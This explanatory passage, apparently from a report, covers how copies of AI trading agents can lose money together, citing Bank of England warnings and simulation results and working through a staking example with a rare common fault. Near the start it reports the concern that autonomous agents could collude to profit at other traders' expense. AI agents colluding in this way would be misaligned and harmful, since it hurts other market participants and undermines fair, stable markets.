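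By November 2026, Hall had a longer list of concerns. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall as saying that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ready presence of other traders to buy or sell. Collusion is a separate problem from shared risk, because agents that collude might all profit at other traders' expense.

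Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the issue at a central banking forum in June. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said AI was reshaping finance quickly. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (Business Times, 2026) reports her concern that agents could amplify volatility if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts. The Financial Policy Committee considered the same question in its November assessment, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026). These are warnings about what could happen, and Kohli's results suggest that regulators should look at agents' risk limits as well as their prompts and models.

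### Which losses copies share

Copies of a model lose together when something they share causes the loss. The shared cause can be the model's weights, or it can be data, software or a rule that agents running on other models also use.

| Cause of loss | Who tends to lose together | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the data | Agents on any model that learn from the same data | 22 of the 25 football runs had no general method for newly promoted teams |
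| A software fault | Every agent using the software | In one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new DXAP positions without protective orders |
| False information from one AI provider | Agents using that provider | In Kohli's simulation, prices fell 1.05% when the provider served 80% of agents and 0.19% when it served 10% |
| The same misleading comments | All agents that read and believe them | Pricing errors grew with the number of agents in the simulations by Ross and colleagues |
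| The same rule for cutting risk | Agents that apply it at the same time | Varying the rules halved the worst falls in the simulation by Kohli |
| An agent's own programming mistake | Usually that agent alone | One garbled command staked 98% of a football agent's money |
| Timing and random choice | Often nobody else | Identical trading agents 15 minutes apart had opposite results |

The independent causes are easy to see from day to day, but several of the shared ones are rare. Kohli's simulated agents hardly changed the market's ordinary volatility, even when they managed 15% of the market. A firm could therefore measure the correlation between its agents' daily profits and conclude that their risks were nearly independent, even if all the agents were about to lose money at once.

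A small chance of a shared loss can change which type grows fastest. Suppose a type has many copies that pool their money after each round, and each copy bets on its own coin, which wins with probability 0.6. Each round also has a 1% chance of a common fault that makes every copy lose its stake. Copies that stake everything grow by 20% in a normal round but lose all their money at the first fault. By Robson's formula, the best stake is 94% of their money, which gives growth of about 19% in a normal round and 15% a round in the long run. With one round a month, there is a 60% chance that no fault occurs in the first four years, and the copies that stake everything would be ahead throughout that time.
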